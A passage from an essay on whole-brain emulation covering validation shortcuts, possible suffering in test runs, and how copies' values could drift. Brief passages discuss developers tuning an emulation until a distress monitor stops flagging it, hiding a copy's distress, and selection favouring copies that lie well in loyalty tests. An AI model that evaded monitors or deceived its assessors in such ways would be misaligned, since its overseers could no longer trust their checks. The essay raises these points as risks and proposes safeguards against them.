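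The first stage, emulating the worm, is unfinished. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, but Shiu and colleagues cite recent work showing that wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the animal. Signals that travel outside the synapses seem to matter too. Fly researchers don't need to wait for a perfect worm emulation and have already learned a lot without one, but a company planning to scan people should be concerned that the worm is unfinished.

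The fly stage has become more demanding, which is good. *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, in The Transmitter, describes a map published in Nature in June 2026 that traces how the fly's nervous system connects to its body. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who worked on the map, called earlier ones "kind of a brain in a vat". Modellers can now try to replace the ready-made walking controllers with a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. If the legs then moved properly without special training, that would be much better evidence than Eon's video.

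Researchers couldn't check most of a mouse emulation against the mouse it was copied from. The Allen Institute puts the current limit of neural recording between tens of thousands and millions of neurons, depending on the technique. Recording a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons would cover about 1.4% of them. Researchers could record a different region in each of many mice, but most of each emulation would still be unchecked. For those parts, they would be relying on what they had learned from worms, flies and fish about predicting a neuron's activity from its structure.

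Animal tests can't guarantee that the first human copy will work, because a monkey can't describe a childhood memory or say that its thoughts feel wrong. But if the copied monkeys kept forgetting what the originals had learned, it would be reckless to copy a person.

### What a hurried team would drop

The team would probably cut recordings from the subject first, because in a person they require surgery and the team can build a model from other people's data instead. This would be an especially bad cut, since nobody can make the recordings once the brain has been sliced.

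Teams in a race would next cut tests of how the emulation responds to disturbances, along with comparisons between the emulation and the real brain at rest. These checks need many separate experiments, and people watching a demonstration can't tell that they were skipped. For example, someone watching a virtual fly eat a banana can't see whether its neurons would respond properly to a drug.

Skipping some animals entirely would save the most time. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder. By the Wellcome estimate, photographing a mouse brain takes 100 microscope-years, so the photography alone would require 50 microscopes running from the first day to meet that deadline. A company on such a schedule will find it hard to spend several years on a fish first. If a rival were about to scan a human, the primate stage would look even easier to skip, because it would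 be slow, expensive and unpopular with the public.

The memory tests a company keeps would depend on its customers. A company selling revival would want to show families that the copy remembers them, while one selling copies as workers would test their skills and might not check personal memories, such as whether an emulated accountant remembers her wedding.

Shuffling a model's connections and running it again takes only computing time, so a team that skips this check is probably worried about the result. A regulator or an investor could require it without slowing anyone down. They could also require an outside group to hold the recordings for the final test, so that the developers can't fit the model to them.

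### Would a bad model be useless anyway?

A developer might reply that nobody needs to force a company to validate its emulations, since a bad copy of a brain wouldn't work. This argument has some merit. Nearly 98% of Prinz's circuits failed to produce a normal rhythm, and shuffling the connections in Shiu's model almost always stopped the feeding response. A human brain has far more parts to get wrong. If a copy woke up, recognised its children and held a sensible conversation, it would be very surprising if most of its wiring were wrong.

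Developers adjust a model's settings until it works, rather than picking them at random. Suppose a brain contained just ten circuits like Prinz's, each independent of the others. The chance that random settings would make all ten work is about 3 in 10<sup>17</sup>, so a working model could hardly be an accident. But about 4 × 10<sup>56</sup> combinations of settings would work, and a search that accepted the first one it found would almost certainly have the wrong settings for the real brain. Measurements of that brain would rule out most of these combinations, but a team in a hurry has fewer measurements.

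Training makes the problem worse, because almost any network can be trained to do something useful. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with exactly the same connections as a fly's brain, trained by reinforcement learning to move a virtual body. The controller may turn out to be useful for robots, but it doesn't need to fire like a fly's brain to control one, and success at walking wouldn't show that it fires like one.

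A better version of the reply is that the brain tolerates noise. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 20%, independently of the others, the errors largely cancel and the average is off by about 0.2%. Small mistakes in tracing and measurement may therefore do little harm. But if the model leaves out a chemical that would have weakened every input by 20%, the errors all run in the same direction and don't cancel. This kind of mistake might go unnoticed until the copy was frightened, exhausted or ill, when the missing chemical would have mattered most.

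A copy can be excellent at its job and still lack half the original's memories. Competition would eventually remove copies that can't do their jobs, but the owner of a capable copy would have little reason to check for missing memories. The original person would have died in the copying and couldn't object.

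## Suffering in test runs

Developers can check an emulation only by running it, and most early versions won't work properly. If emulations can feel, some of those versions will be in pain or terrified. A team in a hurry would run more of them at once and monitor each one less closely.

### How a run could hurt

Wrong settings are the most likely cause of suffering in a test run. Neurons excite one another in loops, and inhibition keeps that activity under control. A modeller who sets the inhibition too low may produce something like an epileptic seizure. A seizure in one part of the brain can leave a person awake and overwhelmed by fear, though one that spreads through the whole brain could be harmless because it usually makes a person unconscious. Other mistakes could cause pain without an injury or keep a copy in panic for the whole run.

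A missing or badly simulated body could also cause suffering. As Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* explains, a brain builds its picture of the world from the senses. It also monitors the body, including carbon dioxide in the blood, and a sharp rise in carbon dioxide feels like suffocation. An engineer who entered the wrong value could make a copy feel suffocated even though it had no lungs. People who lose an arm often feel pain where it used to be, and a copy might feel something similar for its whole body.

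Testers might never find out that a copy was suffering. If the scan damaged the parts of the brain that control speech and movement, the copy could be fully aware but unable to show it, like a patient who wakes during surgery while paralysed by drugs. The engineers would see no response, record a failed run and delete the copy. Behaviour can also suggest suffering that isn't there, since a model of the circuits for crying out might produce a scream without feeling anything.

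Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an early human emulation passing through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. They also note that researchers already simulate diseased brains, often with no apparent thought for the ethics. One of their examples is a 2024 supercomputer study of Parkinson's disease, which mentions in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, have no limitations. This attitude is reasonable for today's models, but it would be a terrible habit to carry over to emulations.

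### How much suffering, and whether identical copies add to it

If a team tries 10,000 settings and runs each for ten minutes of subjective time, the runs total 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. Running 100 copies of each setting to see how much the results vary raises the total to 19 years.

At first, the cost of computing would limit this for human copies. If each copy needs a large data centre, as Schons expects, a team with only one would take 19 years to finish the million runs at natural speed. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human, so the same data centre could perhaps run a thousand mice at once and finish in a week. Animals would therefore probably bear most of the early suffering, and human copies would suffer too as computers got cheaper.

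The total also depends on whether a second identical copy adds anything. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) imagines a terminally ill 21-year-old. Doctors scan her brain just before she dies, and programmers can then give her emulation one good life or run exactly the same life many times. No copy knows about the others or affects the outside world. Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. He is less sure that the repeats are worth anything. He describes a stronger intuition, "replication futility", that they add no value, and a weaker one, "replication inferiority", that they add less than the lives of new people would.

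Kent is writing about good lives, and some of his reasons don't apply to pain. He feels that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting than one with a billion different people, but agony is no easier to bear because someone else has had the same experience. He also suggests that it might be unjust to give Alice many lives when other people could have had one each. The same concern for justice would count against making copies of one volunteer bear all the pain.

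One of his reasons does carry over. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is hard to say why two computers doing identical processing should contain two experiences rather than one. Kent points out that someone could regard a single computer as several by mentally dividing each of its wires. If identical processing produces only one experience, a hundred identical bad runs may be no worse than one. So the people most confident that copies can feel also have the best reason to think that exact duplicates don't count separately.

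The table shows how much this matters for the million runs if all 100 copies of each setting are identical. The middle row is an arbitrary example of replication inferiority.

| How much each repeat counts | Total that counts |
|---|---|
| As much as the first run | 19 years |
| 90% as much as the run before it | 1.9 years |
| Nothing | 69 days |

A team would gain nothing from running exact duplicates, since they would all give the same result, so it would give its 100 copies different noise or different tasks. Kent argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly altered shade in one spot of the visual field, shouldn't change the value of a life much, so near-duplicates should count almost like duplicates. But brains are probably chaotic, so small differences can grow, and a copy that panics at a loud noise isn't having the same experience as one that is calmly counting to ten. Most real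 test runs should therefore probably count separately. If so, the 19-year figure is the better measure of subjective time, though only some of that time would be unpleasant.

### The principle of analogy

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy": unless developers have evidence otherwise, they should assume that an emulated animal has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In his example, reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He proposes this "better safe than sorry" strategy because he expects neither agreement on whether software can suffer nor an easy way to prove it.

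The principle would let scientists hurt emulated mice on the same terms as real ones, provided the authorities agree that the research is worth it. An ethics committee would ask how many mice were involved, how much pain they might feel and whether fewer would do, and it would probably object to an experiment that used a million. The rules for human subjects are much stricter, and no committee would approve a trial in which an unknown share of the participants woke in agony. If applied honestly, the principle would delay human runs until animal work had made bad runs rare.

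In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the simulation isn't close. The counterpart of an epileptic seizure might also mean that there was probably no consciousness, he says, though he finds that case more worrying. But badly tuned emulations, the versions most likely to suffer, also produce activity that doesn't match. A company could cite its own failed validation as proof that nobody was suffering, and so give those versions the least protection.

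A narrower exception would mostly fix this. Developers could set the presumption aside if the copy's activity resembled that of a real brain under deep anaesthesia, or if the model lacked whole systems that an animal needs in order to feel anything. Strange activity alone wouldn't be enough. Bradley and Saad similarly hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own.

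### Could software feel pain?

Some philosophers and scientists think that no emulation on an ordinary computer could feel anything. John Searle argued that minds depend on the physical powers of real brains, so simulating a brain needn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. An ordinary computer scores very low on this measure whatever program it runs, so a perfect emulation could talk like a person and experience almost nothing.

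Functionalists reply that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. They think pain is less like a storm, which wets nothing when simulated, than like calculation, since a simulated calculator gives real answers. In support, they imagine surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person would behave as before and keep insisting that burns hurt. If the pain had gone, it would have either vanished with one particular neuron or faded without the person noticing, and neither seems likely.

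In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on a being's moral status. If they are right, a copy that feels pain matters as much as a person who feels the same pain. But Searle could accept that and still deny that the copy feels pain.

Sandberg hopes that a human emulation would help to settle this, since researchers could ask it whether it was conscious and whether it was in pain. It might help less than he hopes, because a faithful emulation would copy the machinery that makes people say they are conscious, and would therefore say so even if Searle were right. Its answers would be more useful for finding out which runs cause pain, assuming that some do.

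Precautions are worthwhile even if a developer is unsure whether emulations can feel. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that they can, and that if they can, the emulation suffers throughout one run in twenty. A million ten-minute runs would then cause about 35 days of suffering in expectation, which is a lot to accept to save a few weeks of engineering.

Integrated information theory also has limits as an excuse for ignoring suffering in test runs, because it implies that what an emulation feels depends on the hardware. The same emulation might feel nothing on ordinary processors and a great deal on chips whose circuits physically imitate neurons. A company that relied on the theory would have to promise never to move its emulations to such chips.

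### Metzinger's moratorium

Because of this uncertainty, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it (*Artificial Suffering*, 2021). He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could cause such an increase because they might eventually far outnumber people, and nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. Meanwhile, he wants scientists to study suffering so that governments could lift the ban early or extend it, depending on the results.

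Metzinger has long expected the first conscious machines to suffer. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he compares them to infants scientists deliberately engineered to have mental disabilities. The machines would feel their deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee.

He lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a model of itself so that it experiences the suffering as its own, have some states that feel bad, and be unable to recognise those states as products of its own processing. Reliably blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. That is useful for designing a new kind of mind, but it doesn't help much with emulation, because a faithful copy of a human brain would meet all four conditions if it met the first, and removing one would make the copy less faithful.

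Krzanowski (2024) argues in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* that Metzinger's proposal is unsound in its current form and rests on a category error. Shoji Nagataki of Chukyo University, who reviewed the paper, takes its main complaint to be that Metzinger mixes factual assumptions with speculative ones, when a demand for real action needs more than conceptual argument. This is a fair criticism of a ban on every kind of artificial consciousness, since almost any complex program might be conscious on some theory. It is less convincing for emulation, where developers would be copying a brain already known to suffer.

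The scope of the ban is a more practical problem. A rule against "knowingly" risking consciousness might cover a model of a fly, or only a model of a human. It could also block the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Metzinger admits that research on suffering might itself create the first artificial suffering. Sandberg instead thinks people will have to build these systems to learn whether they feel.

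A narrower ban seems better. Governments could allow work on worms and flies but forbid whole-brain runs of mammals until developers show they can detect distress. Schons's timetable puts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s at the earliest. On that timetable, Metzinger's date would hardly delay human emulation, but it might delay mouse emulation by more than a decade.

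Companies might object that if they hold back, a crueller rival will win. Bradley and Saad answer that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it speeds up the race the others fear. They add that the leader has a special duty not to start such a race. Their answer undermines the excuse as a moral justification, but companies still have the same incentive to race.

The incentive has to come from outside. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would do it better than a central monopoly. This is compatible with the race model, in which fewer teams usually means less danger, if the developers merge but the institutions that inspect them stay separate.

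### The flies that played Doom

A fruit fly's connectome, released in September 2026, is a simple test case for the principle of analogy. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced on 3 September that the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons. By the following Monday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers were showing it playing the shooting game Doom and Super Mario 64.

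*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists more of these projects. People trained the virtual fly to play a rhythm game, put it to work in Minecraft, connected it to a robot, set it up to trade cryptocurrency and fed it "Flytok". Some onlookers were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault, who writes a newsletter on neuroscience and AI, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains aren't conscious and that nobody is tormenting them.

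Mineault's first reason is that most of the projects whose code he could find don't run a complete loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The creator of the rhythm-game fly said it had overlearned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it played well. Mineault says the fly's wiring is irrelevant in those cases.

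His other reason is that the connectome leaves out the strength and timing of synapses and the electrical properties of neurons, so these models, like Shiu's, use guessed, borrowed or fitted values.

These are good reasons to deny that the flies are emulations. They don't quite prove that the programs feel nothing, because proving that would take a theory of consciousness. But under the principle of analogy, developers should assume feeling only in a system that closely copies an animal's brain, and these programs don't. So there is no more reason to worry about a Doom-playing network with a fly's wiring than about any other network that plays Doom. Losing a life in the game changes a score that the training software uses, but it needn't involve the neurons that a real fly uses to detect injury.

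The answer would change if a model closed the loop between sensing and acting, matched a living fly's activity at rest and learned to avoid whatever had hurt it. Even then, the principle of treating a virtual fly like a real one would give it little protection. Ars Technica notes that the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. If flies do suffer, people following the principle would make the same mistake with virtual flies that they already make with real ones.

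The speed of the public's response is more worrying than the games. Within days of the release, strangers were using the wiring data however they liked, and nobody could have made them follow a welfare rule because the data were public. This did no harm with a fly's connectome, but it could with a working emulation of a mouse. A team that wants to publish such an emulation for the sake of openness should settle the question of welfare first.

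### What the safeguards would cost

Keeping runs short can protect copies and save time. Running all 10,000 settings for one second each would take less than three hours of subjective time. If faults had appeared in nine settings out of ten by then, only 1,000 would need the full ten minutes, and the total would fall from 69 days to about a week. A hurried team would probably do this anyway to save computing. But later versions would still have to run for days to show whether they can sleep or remember the previous day. And if waking up is the worst part, many short runs could be worse than a few long ones.

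Virtual painkillers would take almost as little effort. Sandberg thinks they could work much better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. But a run without pain doesn't test the pain system, so the team would need some runs with the signals left in. Painkillers also wouldn't relieve panic, suffocation or grief.

Bradley and Saad object that disabling an emulation's pain centre from the outset would probably impair its ability to function, which would be bad for the emulation and make it less useful. People born unable to feel pain do injure themselves badly. The objection is strongest for a mind that still has to learn how to avoid injury. A copy of an adult already knows not to touch a hot stove, and ten minutes without pain should do it no more harm than a dental anaesthetic. The objection therefore isn't a good reason to leave the pain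 in during short tests.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a developer gains by removing the appearance of suffering, whether or not the suffering stops. It might take months to find out why a copy is in agony, but only an afternoon to disconnect its voice and relax its simulated face. The copy would then look calm in a demonstration, but this would be worse than doing nothing because it would take away the copy's only way to complain. Inspectors would need access to the copy's raw neural activity as well as to whatever the company chose to show them.

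Distress monitors would watch that activity and stop a run automatically. Work on living animals suggests that outward signs aren't enough to detect pain. ScienceBlog describes a test at ETH Zurich of a system that films mice in a dark box to assess their pain after brain surgery. People watching the cages almost never notice this pain, and implants on the animals' heads can interfere with cameras that read their faces. Emulation developers could read every simulated neuron, but they would still need to know which patterns mean pain. They could learn this from healthy animals, but as Bradley and Saad point out, an early emulation may spend much of its time in states far outside the normal range, where that knowledge may not apply. A good monitor could take years to build, though it would take hardly any time to use.

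Even an imperfect monitor would help. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 settings cause distress, and that the monitor flags 90% of those and no others. Once the team discards the 1,800 flagged settings, 200 of the remaining 8,200 cause distress, so the share falls from 20% to 2.4%. But if the developers then adjust the emulation until the monitor stops flagging it, they may lose this benefit by settling on a version that suffers in a way the monitor misses. An outside group could guard against this by keeping a second monitor that the developers never see.

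When an alarm goes off, the team can pause the copy and save it instead of deleting it. Pausing takes a moment, and a paused copy presumably feels nothing. But saved copies take up a lot of storage. At one to three petabytes each, a million human copies would fill one to three zettabytes, roughly as much as the raw images of a whole human brain. Copies of one scan would share a lot of data, which should reduce this considerably. The team could save still more space by keeping only the settings and inputs and rebuilding a copy when needed, but they would then have to replay the run, including the painful part.

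Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because somebody has to decide when to make them and what eventually happens to them. A copy that nobody restarts is no better off than one that the team deleted. Pausing is still worthwhile because it leaves open the chance of a repair, but the team should say in advance who will review the paused copies and when.

The most expensive safeguard is lasting care for the copies that testing damages. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his paper's argument that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human in the same condition, it would be wrong to do it to the emulation. Developers might then end up with many "patients" who use up resources, add nothing to the research and have no realistic chance of a cure.

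The principle of analogy allows painless deletion of emulated animals, since laboratories routinely kill mice at the end of an experiment. For human copies, a lot depends on how long they have lived. Deleting a copy after ten minutes and restarting from the same scan is a bit like making someone forget ten minutes, at least for people who think identity lies mostly in memory. Sandberg similarly suggests that an emulation destroyed and restored from a backup would suffer only a partial death. A copy that has lived for five years would lose far more, and restarting the original scan wouldn't bring that copy back.

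Deleting a copy doesn't undo its pain. Sandberg leaves open whether a human emulation could volunteer for agonising tests, knowing that the team would delete it and restore a backup. The backup might be happy with this arrangement, but the deleted copy would still have suffered. Nor can a company make up for that suffering by giving the finished copies delightful lives. Bradley and Saad compare this to trying to make up for a theft from one person with a generous gift to another. They accept that deletion might sometimes be a mercy, but a developer can't justify a whole programme on the grounds that the copies it made were so miserable that they were better off dead.

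Caring for damaged copies needn't be impossibly expensive, because a company could run them slowly. At natural speed, 100 damaged human copies might need 100 large data centres. At a hundredth of that speed, they could take turns on one, and each would live about three and a half days a year. If their virtual surroundings slowed down too, they wouldn't notice the slowdown, although friends and relatives outside would seem to age very fast. A company that had to set aside the money for this care before its first human run would have a strong reason to damage as few copies as possible.

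## How a copy's values and sanity could drift

A copy that runs without obvious distress can still have different values from its original, or worse mental health. These differences may be present when the copy first wakes, because the scan missed something or the engineers guessed a setting wrong. They may also develop later, as the copy adjusts to an unfamiliar kind of existence or lives for a very long time. A group of copies can also drift without any member changing, if the owner keeps deleting some and duplicating others.

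No human brain has been emulated yet, so the evidence comes from people whose brains or surroundings changed. That evidence shows reasonably well how character can change, but it is a poor guide to how often a copy's character would change.

### Errors in the scan and the settings

Suppose a person has 20 traits that matter, such as honesty and patience, and that each has a 98% chance of surviving scanning and modelling. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. About a third of copies would therefore have at least one changed trait.

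Copies of one scan share its faults, so a company that runs a million copies of one worker should expect a one-in-three chance that all of them are faulty, rather than 330,000 faulty copies.

The traits probably don't fail independently, because they depend on shared circuits and chemicals. If a model gets one of these wrong, several traits will probably change together. The table keeps the 98% figure for each trait and varies how the failures are related.

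| How the traits fail | Chance that all 20 survive |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same copy | 60% |
| Independently | 67% |
| In five independent groups of four | 90% |
| All together or not at all | 98% |

In every row, the average copy loses 0.4 traits. In the last row, 2% of copies keep none of the original's character, even though that row looks the safest.

In frontotemporal dementia, several traits can fail together. One form of the disease damages the front of the brain and can make people dishonest, tactless and cold. According to the review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, these patients often treat accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible.

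In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols investigated which symptoms make a patient seem like a different person. They recruited 248 people through online support groups for patients' families and friends. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement and so served as a comparison. Most respondents were the patient's partner and saw them every day. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed on traits closely tied to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, and on traits barely related to it, such as curiosity and humour. They also answered questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

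| Average rating | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so their severity doesn't explain the differences. Strohminger and Nichols fitted a statistical model to data from all the patients. Moral change was by far the best predictor of seeming like someone else. Its standardised coefficient was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship after accounting for the other symptoms. The coefficient for language problems was 0.15, and those for memory loss and changes in non-moral traits were close to zero.

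Memory may matter more than that last result suggests. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, though the sample was too small to tell whether the effect was real. But *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced* reports that carers' sense of continuity with a partner who had dementia was unrelated to ratings of the partner's memory problems or depression.

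Caution is also warranted because the respondents were volunteers who were comparing the patient with someone they remembered from years earlier. A wife whose husband has become cruel might also mark him down on every question. *The moral self and moral duties* acknowledges that the design of its related experiment can't fully separate "he is less like himself" from "he is someone else".

The worrying result for emulation is that a person's character can change while their memory stays intact. A copy might remember its wedding, do its old job well and still have changed in the way its family would mind most. We can't use the dementia evidence to estimate how likely a scan is to cause this, because the disease kills cells over several years, while a wrong setting could affect every cell of one type at once. The closest parallel would be a brain whose frontal regions received no preservative.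 In the best-preserved human brain that Song knows of, the preservative did not reach some regions.

A wrong setting is more like deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a small part of the brain. Doctors use it mainly to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020) reports in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some patients became hypersexual afterwards and others became more apathetic.

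Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation itself causes personality changes. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that Parkinson's disease and its treatments can also alter mood, personality and thinking. Randomised trials would help to separate these causes, but Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of them as a general weakness of the research. Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence for their worries about personality. In response, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's team wanted could show whether stimulation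 directly causes the changes. One likely difficulty is that the average may hardly change if some patients become reckless and others listless.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports the most reassuring result. It followed 49 Parkinson's patients and their care partners, who rated the characteristics each patient most feared losing. Both groups rated those characteristics as stronger after the operation than before. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and the operation may simply have let patients show their character again after being too stiff or tired to be good company.

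Some changes are welcome. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change in the person may be part of recovering from the disorder. A copy that woke without its original's lifelong anxiety would also have drifted, and it might be glad of the change.

These patients are evidence that altering the activity of a few circuits can change someone's drives without erasing their memories. Their cases don't show how often engineers would get those circuits wrong in an emulation. Doctors can adjust a stimulator when a patient or relative complains, but an emulation's developers might not hear from anyone who knew the original.

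### A strange existence

*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) argues that even a perfect copy would need some kind of body, real or virtual, because the brain doesn't keep judgement and planning separate from sensing and moving. A delay between moving an arm and seeing it move can ruin the sense of being present in a body.

People adapt quickly to new bodies. Linssen and Lemmens describe how volunteers who control a robot and see through its camera soon feel that they are where the robot is. If someone holds the robot over a cliff, the volunteers' skin responds as though they were in danger themselves. But a new body can influence behaviour too. In virtual reality experiments, people inferred from their avatar's appearance what sort of character they were supposed to have, then acted accordingly. A company might therefore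 make its copies more deferential by giving them bodies that look servile.

Isolation can affect a healthy mind within days. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room. They wore goggles that let in light but blurred everything, and cardboard cuffs that limited their sense of touch. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many saw things that weren't there. The psychologists also played them recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real. The isolated students' beliefs shifted more than those of students who heard the talks under normal conditions.

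Expectation may explain part of this. In the 1960s, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe showed half the volunteers in an experiment a panic button and asked them to sign an alarming release form. All the volunteers then spent four hours in an ordinary room. The half who had been alarmed reported more symptoms than the others, although nobody was deprived of anything. A developer who tells a new copy to expect madness may help cause it.

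The McGill results are a good reason not to leave a copy in an empty virtual room. But developers could provide a detailed world and other people to talk to, so the results don't show that emulations in general would go mad. Company seems to help a lot. In a simulated Mars mission in Moscow, all six crew members completed 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft, though some slept badly and one reported symptoms of depression for much of the time. However, the men had volunteered together and knew when they would get out.

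Running much faster than humans would isolate a copy in a way no one has studied. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience almost 17 hours while its sister spoke for one minute. Its only practical company would be other fast copies, perhaps including many of itself.

### A very long life

Hanson expects emulations to wear out mentally. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he guesses that even those that keep working will be useful for only about a hundred subjective years before they have to retire and run more slowly. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, that career would last about five weeks of real time.

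He explains why in a blog post, *Why Does Software Rot?*. He argues that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another, and he sees this in brains, software, product designs and species. He says a system's content is easy to add to, but its architecture is hard to change without changing everything built on it. An emulated accountant with eighty years' experience could learn a new tax rate but might never get used to an economy in which most taxpayers were copies.

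The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that good software often becomes more flexible with age. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one type of personal computer, and after years of updates it runs much of the internet. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture happened to suit a stable problem. He may well be right, but this makes his claim hard to test, because any system that stays flexible can be said to have had the right architecture.

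A reader in *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion on the same blog, makes a more important objection. Cells throughout the body decline with age, which may explain why older people think more slowly. An emulation needn't include ageing cells, so if they are the cause, a copy could be as adaptable at 300 as at 50. The reply in the discussion is that it's far from obvious that all mental decline has this cause. Studies of living people can't easily settle the question, because people with the most experience also tend to have the oldest cells.

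A copy could become inflexible without acquiring new values, and it might keep its original's principles longer than the original would have. Memory could be a bigger problem. Linssen and Lemmens suggest in a footnote that human brains may be unsuited to lives of thousands of years because memories could be lost or interfere with one another. A copy that had forgotten everyone its original loved might still be sane, but it would have lost many of the reasons for what it cared about.

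High speed also gives people outside less time to notice a change. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), supposes that each generation of copies has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Because thousands of subjective years could pass in one calendar year, he puts the chance of a seizure at around 40% a year. That implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> is 39%. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats the generations as independent, though a long history of respecting property might make the next generation more likely to respect it.

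Most copies wouldn't live long enough for their values or sanity to drift. Hanson expects the typical copy to last only a few hours before it ends or retires. The risk lies with the experienced copies that owners use as templates, because every short-lived copy inherits any drift in its template.

### Which copies the owner keeps

Caplan also argues that employers would scan the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Emulations would then be a very odd sample of humanity, but their values wouldn't have drifted, because a faithful copy of a docile person would be docile. Selection causes drift when an owner chooses among different versions of the same person. Many versions could exist, because copies could differ in their settings, experiences and deliberate alterations.

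Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of one woman, 50 of which don't mind being deleted because of a quirk in their settings. In each round of copying, the company makes twice as many successors from each indifferent copy as from each of the others. Indifferent copies make up 63% of the workforce after five rounds and 98% after ten. The workforce as a whole then no longer resembles the original woman, even though no copy has changed its mind.

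Shulman describes how an owner might change copies deliberately. It could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the others. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. He expects most such alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Competition could then force the owner's rivals to adopt a productive alteration even if it also raised the risk of insanity or changed the copies' values.

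Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, lists values that selection might favour, mostly drawing on Hanson's book. Copies would multiply if they wanted many copies of themselves, accepted that some would have very short lives, and thought a life with little leisure was worth living. If they rarely suffered, they might also care less about other people's suffering. Oesterheld warns that such arguments should shift probabilities by a few percentage points at most. That seems right for the prediction about suffering, which depends on several uncertain steps. Willingness to be copied is a much safer prediction, at least where owners need the copies' cooperation, because a copy that successfully refuses leaves no successors.

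Selection would remove some kinds of madness, because an owner has no use for a bookkeeper whose delusions interfere with her work. But it wouldn't reliably remove dishonesty, since a copy that lies well might do better in an assessment than one that admits its doubts. Shulman suggests using psychological tests, staged situations and inspection of the software to find out where a copy's loyalties lie. An owner would learn from these whether the copy was loyal to the company, but that loyalty could itself be a change from the original, who might have been proud of not being loyal to any company.

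### Would a perfect copy stay the same?

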